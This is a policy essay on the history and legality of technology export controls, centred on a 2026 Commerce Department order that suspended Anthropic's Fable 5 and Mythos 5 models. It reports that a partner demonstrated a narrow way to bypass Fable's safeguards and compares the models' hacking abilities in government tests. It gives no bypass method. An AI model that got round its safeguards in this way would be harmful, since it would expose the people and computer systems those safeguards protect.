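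Much of the most useful evidence is secret. Governments know which licences they refused and may know how foreign weapons perform, but they rarely publish either. The officials who have seen the classified evidence often have to defend the policy too. Outsiders learned how the Soviet programme worked largely because one KGB officer revealed it, and nobody has published a comparable set of Chinese documents.

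Results also depend on how long after a restriction researchers measure its effects. Share prices react within days, and companies may replace their suppliers within a few years, but a new chipmaking industry can take more than a decade to build. A study that ends after three years could record the damage to the target but miss a competitor that emerges later in response. Foreign encryption products and "ITAR-free" satellites, for example, both developed over several years.

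### The strongest arguments on each side

The case for export restrictions is strongest for products that few companies can make. China has not received an EUV lithography machine from ASML, and its chipmakers spend heavily to work around not having one. Restrictions on chips have raised costs too. One expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800s to match an American company's 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, though many commentators declared the controls a failure after DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

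Supporters of export restrictions can add that failures are easier to see than successes. Newspapers around the world covered Huawei's release of a phone with an advanced Chinese chip in 2023, but a weapon that engineers never finished for lack of a part would attract no attention.

The best case against the restrictions is that China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. Its companies compete in world markets, work with foreign suppliers and have many customers at home. They have already used foreign technology to build leading solar panel and battery industries. China is also a far more important trading partner for the countries that would have to enforce the rules. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

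On this view, restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy from each other and take revenue from the American firms that are supposed to stay ahead. The New York Fed study supports both points. *Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further and suggests that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. That is harder to accept, because engineers who learn to do more with fewer chips could usually do even better with more. The argument is stronger for Chinese toolmakers, which gain customers when foreign machines are banned.

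The disagreement is partly about which time frame matters. If a technology will matter most in the next few years, a short delay could be worth the lost sales, even if China eventually builds its own supply chain. If the rivalry lasts for decades, as the Cold War did, the customers and revenue American companies lose now will matter more.

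## AI models and the argument from precedent

American officials restricted AI chips partly to slow China's development of advanced AI models. In January 2025 they tried to restrict the export of the models themselves, and in June 2026 they restricted the use of two models that customers accessed over the internet. Supporters of such measures can point to a century of export restrictions on other privately made products. How much those precedents support the measures depends on whether officials restrict the model or its answers.

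### The January 2025 rule on model weights

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send questions over the internet, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

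In its last week in office, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce list, as entry 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send them to any country. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry covered models whose training took at least 10^26 calculations.

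An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second. If a developer achieved 40 per cent of that speed in practice, reaching the threshold with 20,000 of these chips would take:

10^26 / (20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

Like other technical limits, this one was an imperfect proxy for capability, because a model trained with fewer calculations could still be very capable. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3 per cent of the calculations set as the limit.

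The bureau wanted to control where developers stored the weights because, it reasoned, stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". An exception covered exports by companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, unless the destination was under an American arms embargo. The rule did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one. It also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a customer in Brazil could still put questions to an American model.

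The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Some allies had objected to being put in a middle tier of countries that faced caps on imported computing power. The administration did not replace the rule with another on weights, but it still had broad powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

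### The letter of 12 June 2026

The American AI developer Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as essentially the company's Mythos model with safeguards added for public use. Anthropic had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company had reported that a preview version on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

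At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain an individual licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

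Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. A company can estimate a customer's location from their internet connection, but a French student in Ohio looks much the same online as an American one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of all its users at short notice, and Lutnick had threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties.

### How each side explained it

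Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a reported way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Sacks said the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export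 controls on latest AI models*, reported that another official accused the company of "recklessness".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), by contrast, describes the bypass as narrow and says it revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. According to the company, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find these flaws without a bypass. It also said that American and British officials, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a method that defeated them generally.

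Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass. It had tried to make bypasses narrow or very expensive to develop, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. It said that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release an advanced model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

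Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimising the problem, and officials had an interest in defending a drastic step. The Commerce Department could have helped outsiders judge by publishing at least part of its technical assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such evaluations. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

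Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible reason. Some reporting suggested that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but it relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

### The return of the two models

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

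The more dangerous model, Mythos, therefore became available again first. Anthropic could supply it to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable, the public version with safeguards, stayed unavailable. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who used the models, since they could check a short list of organisations but not millions of customers.

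Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. International customers regained access to Fable the next day, with tighter safeguards. The tighter safeguards suggest that Anthropic had something it could improve, but they do not show whether the original problem was serious enough to justify 18 days of restrictions, because a company in that position would have agreed to many changes to restore access to its product.

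### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Export law covers technology as well as physical goods, but the government still had to identify what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| Possible export | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them and foreign sites that store them | Ordinary customers never receive them |
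| Particular answers | Foreign customers who receive controlled information | The letter did not identify any such answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign customer | Officials had not usually treated remote use of software as an export |

Export control law applies most clearly to model weights. If a foreign engineer at Anthropic can open the weight files, the company has arguably released technology to that engineer, which is a deemed export. A licence requirement limited to weights would have affected some of the staff best able to repair the safeguards, but the public could have kept using Fable.

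Access is harder to fit into the law, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses. The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that merely having potential access to technology does not either. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, source code or design.

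Cloud services are the closest comparison. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export rules if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Many companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the law firm wrote.

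The government's best counterargument is based on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If customers can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, the difference between using a model and obtaining it is less clear.

*Harvard Law Review* replies with an analogy to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, but BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The mere possibility of extracting technology has therefore not been enough to establish a deemed export. The analogy is limited because sending object code abroad can still require a licence, but a foreign customer of a hosted model doesn't receive the object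 code.

Officials could instead have focused on particular answers from the model. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer containing such information might count as technology. This theory avoids the argument about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company could not reliably filter out the controlled information, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it could.

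### The powers that Lutnick cited

One of the two legal powers Lutnick cited, BIS regulation § 744.22, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it found no precedent for using this power to restrict every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

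A worldwide requirement could still serve the regulation's aim, because a Russian agency might open an account through a company in a third country. The United States has used the same reasoning to require licences for AI chips in countries where it suspected smuggling. A narrower letter could have required licences for the countries of concern and strict identity checks elsewhere, though Anthropic would have needed time to introduce the checks.

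The other power came from the 2018 Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The Act lists telling a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control, which helps the government's case. But it links these controls to a process for identifying the technologies, and officials had not publicly put Anthropic's models through that process.

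On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised this problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the Act's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard. Kessler later said that "is-informed" letters do not need the usual review, an explanation that fits § 744.22 better than the interim power.

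Sanctions law offers no easy alternative. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models in a temporary category on the Commerce list and publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know whether their models were controlled, but the question of whether remote access is an export would remain open.

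### A lawsuit that ended with the restriction

Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in a lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product, and that the order exceeded the 2018 Act. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials.

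Legion was in some ways a better plaintiff than Anthropic, which was negotiating with the department and would need its goodwill for later models. But the 2018 Act rules out most ordinary court review, so Legion would probably have had to prove that officials clearly exceeded their powers. The advisory opinions on cloud services would have helped Legion, although an agency can sometimes change its interpretation of its own rules.

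No judge decided the issue. Legion dropped the case in July after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The encryption cases also ended when officials changed the rules, but only after years of litigation and several rulings.

### Voluntary review backed by a threat

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" for early access.

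OpenAI did something similar on 26 June. It had shown its next models to the government, and at the government's request it released them first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step towards wider release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

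Participation is officially voluntary. But when a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that declines the review therefore risks a letter like Anthropic's. An October analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

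The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that officials already claim. The chip rules of 16 November avoid the problem by restricting the data centres that serve Chinese customers, so BIS does not have to treat each remote use as an export.

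### The argument in four steps

A defender of export restrictions on AI models could argue from history as follows:

1. Democratic governments have long restricted exports of technology that private companies made and owned.
2. They did so because of what the item could do and who would receive it, and not because of who made it.
3. Advanced AI models are like the earlier items in both respects.
4. Restricting exports of AI models therefore continues a settled practice.

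The history of missiles, chips, encryption and lithography machines leaves little doubt that democracies restrict exports of privately made technology, though the practice they share is narrower than American practice. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all require licences to export listed goods, software and technical information, but Dutch and Japanese law restrict their citizens' services mainly when those services involve weapons. The shared practice therefore supports requiring a licence to export model weights more strongly than it supports requiring one to answer foreigners' questions.

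### Two ways to judge what an item can do

The second step treats an item's abilities as the reason for restricting it. Hoefer points out that officials can apply this idea either by restricting only models that let an adversary do something it could not already do with other models, or by restricting any model with a dangerous ability, even if similar models are available.

Anthropic relied on the first approach when it said that other public models could find the same flaws. Its argument is strong if those models were equivalent, because the letter then kept little from adversaries that they could not get elsewhere. The case for the second approach is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model can do something new may act too late.

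Past practice supports both relaxing export limits as a technology spreads and keeping them when other countries don't take part. The United States repeatedly raised its speed limits for computer exports as faster machines became widely available, but it still restricts missile exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which China has never joined. Precedent therefore doesn't settle which approach officials should use for AI. In both cases, though, manufacturers could read the limits in advance, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction three days after releasing Fable.

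### One company and one letter

Critics also suspect that the maker's identity influenced the June 2026 export restriction. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

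In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case about the designation, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit took a view more favourable to the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

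The Pentagon's motives do not prove that the Commerce Department shared them. Commerce acted under a different law, after a specific report about a new product, and withdrew the restriction once it was satisfied with the safeguards. Restricting exports by a letter to a single company is also an established method, which officials used for Nvidia's chips in 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's limited release two weeks later suggests that the government's concern went beyond Anthropic.

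But the earlier letters do not fully answer the objection. The 2022 letter to Nvidia named its chips, but officials also restricted AMD's chips and, six weeks later, published technical limits for the whole industry. Those limits made it possible to check that equivalent products faced the same rule. After the letter to Anthropic, the department withdrew the restriction without publishing any standard, so a rival could not tell whether the restriction would have covered its own model. The second step of the argument fits control lists well, but it fits this letter only if officials would have treated an equally capable model from another company the same way.

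### A service that stays on the company's servers

The most basic difficulty in comparing AI models with earlier items is that companies sell them differently. ASML ships a machine and Nvidia ships a chip, and each loses most of its control after delivery. Anthropic keeps the model and supplies only its answers, so it can monitor how a customer uses the service and cut off access within minutes.

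American law has nevertheless restricted services before. Loral broke the ITAR by sending only advice, and the 2022 chip rules covered American engineers' work on foreign machines in China. These cases show that the absence of a physical product is no general defence. However, the legal texts were clearer in those cases, because the ITAR expressly cover defence services and BIS had published a rule about support for chipmaking. By contrast, BIS had told companies that remote use of ordinary cloud software was not an export.

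With a hosted service, unlike exported goods, officials can also ask the company to block certain requests, check customers' identities or report suspicious use. The United States reasoned similarly when it preferred that companies sell satellite images rather than satellites. Treating hosted access as strictly as a transfer of weights would remove some of the advantage of keeping a model closed.

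### Losing the product at home

An export restriction normally leaves the domestic market open. Nvidia could still sell H100s in Texas after officials stopped its sales to China, and Netscape could offer Americans a browser with 128-bit keys. But after the letter of 12 June, Americans lost access to the restricted product along with everyone else.

The government can reply that it never banned domestic use. Deemed-export rules have affected people inside the United States for decades, and Anthropic could in principle have built a system to check nationality. But officials gave the company 90 minutes to comply. They could hardly have expected it to keep serving Americans, so the order was in effect a recall.

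In *Curtiss-Wright*, the Supreme Court allowed the President special latitude because the ban concerned foreign affairs. That reason is less convincing if an export order predictably takes a product away from American customers, which weakens the link with earlier cases.

The episode also raises doubts about the choice of law. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials may have used the wrong instrument for a disputed safety measure because export law was immediately available. If officials thought that anyone could use Fable for serious cyberattacks, a rule about foreigners did not address American criminals. If they feared only foreign intelligence services, turning the model off for American hospitals and software companies was an unwanted side effect. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people who used the models to defend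 computer systems.

### Copies that cost almost nothing

People can copy model weights almost for free, and both sides of the debate can cite this. Easy copying strengthens the case for guarding closed weights, because one theft could give an adversary a permanent copy, whereas a stolen lithography machine would still need spare parts and engineers. Running a large model takes many chips, which limits some thieves but not a government with its own data centres.

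Export restrictions are harder to justify once a comparable model is public, because models are easy to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight AI to encryption software, which spread despite export controls. An American licence requirement can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, and a customer who has downloaded them no longer depends on the developer.

A test in July 2026 suggests how close the substitutes were. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models. They switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

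| Test, as Woodward and Rogoyski report it | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent software flaws for which the model achieved the most severe kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was not a full substitute for the best closed models, so restricting them could still have denied an adversary something valuable. But it could carry out an entire attack on a weakly defended network, and its safeguards did not prevent such attempts. Restricting a closed model therefore delays an adversary's access to similar capabilities until open models catch up, and officials need to judge how long that will take. A lead of a few months might give software companies enough time to repair the flaws that the new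 model can find, but the restriction would do much less to stop a rival from eventually having such a model.

A closed model on guarded servers is more like ASML's EUV machine than like PGP in that foreigners cannot download it and few companies can make an equivalent. The resemblance lasts only while the weights stay secure and competitors remain behind, and distillation may help competitors catch up sooner.

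### Legal power, legitimacy and likely success

Citing a "precedent" can mean claiming that a government has the legal power to do something, that people have good reason to accept its use of that power, or that similar measures have worked. The history of export restrictions supports some of these claims more strongly than others.

The legal case for controlling model weights is strong. Congress has given officials wide authority over technology, courts have let them decide which items are sensitive, and a company can transfer weights. If BIS listed the weights of closed models again, a company would have difficulty persuading a judge that BIS lacked the power to do so. The case for controlling access to models is much weaker, because BIS's own guidance suggested otherwise and no court has ruled on the June letter. Past restrictions on other technology cannot give BIS a power that the statute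 does not contain, but Congress could grant that power by passing a law such as the Remote Access Security Act.

Long use doesn't make a practice legitimate. British ministers had relied on the 1939 Act for decades when the Scott inquiry criticised it. Published lists, stated reasons and deadlines are now accepted parts of export control, even though officials can depart from them. A rule for AI models that included them could fairly be called a continuation of existing practice. Lutnick's letter had weaker support from precedent, because his department published no criteria and consulted no other department. The Republican and Democratic members of Congress who questioned the letter did not deny that some models might need restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should create a licensing framework with clear standards if the government intends to switch advanced models on and off.

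Allied governments also have to decide whether to accept American control. The French President warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS signals until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo although it was allied with the United States, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. The three together spent tens of billions of dollars. Galileo is the more telling example because Russia and China would probably have wanted independent systems anyway.

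Past successes are the least certain guide, because restrictions have worked best where there were few suppliers and governments cooperated. American developers may be among the few suppliers of the most advanced closed models, so restricting exports could plausibly achieve a short delay. But an allied government that loses access without warning has more reason to fund its own model or adopt an open Chinese one. Exempting trusted allies from the start, as the January 2025 rule partly did, would give them less reason to seek alternatives.
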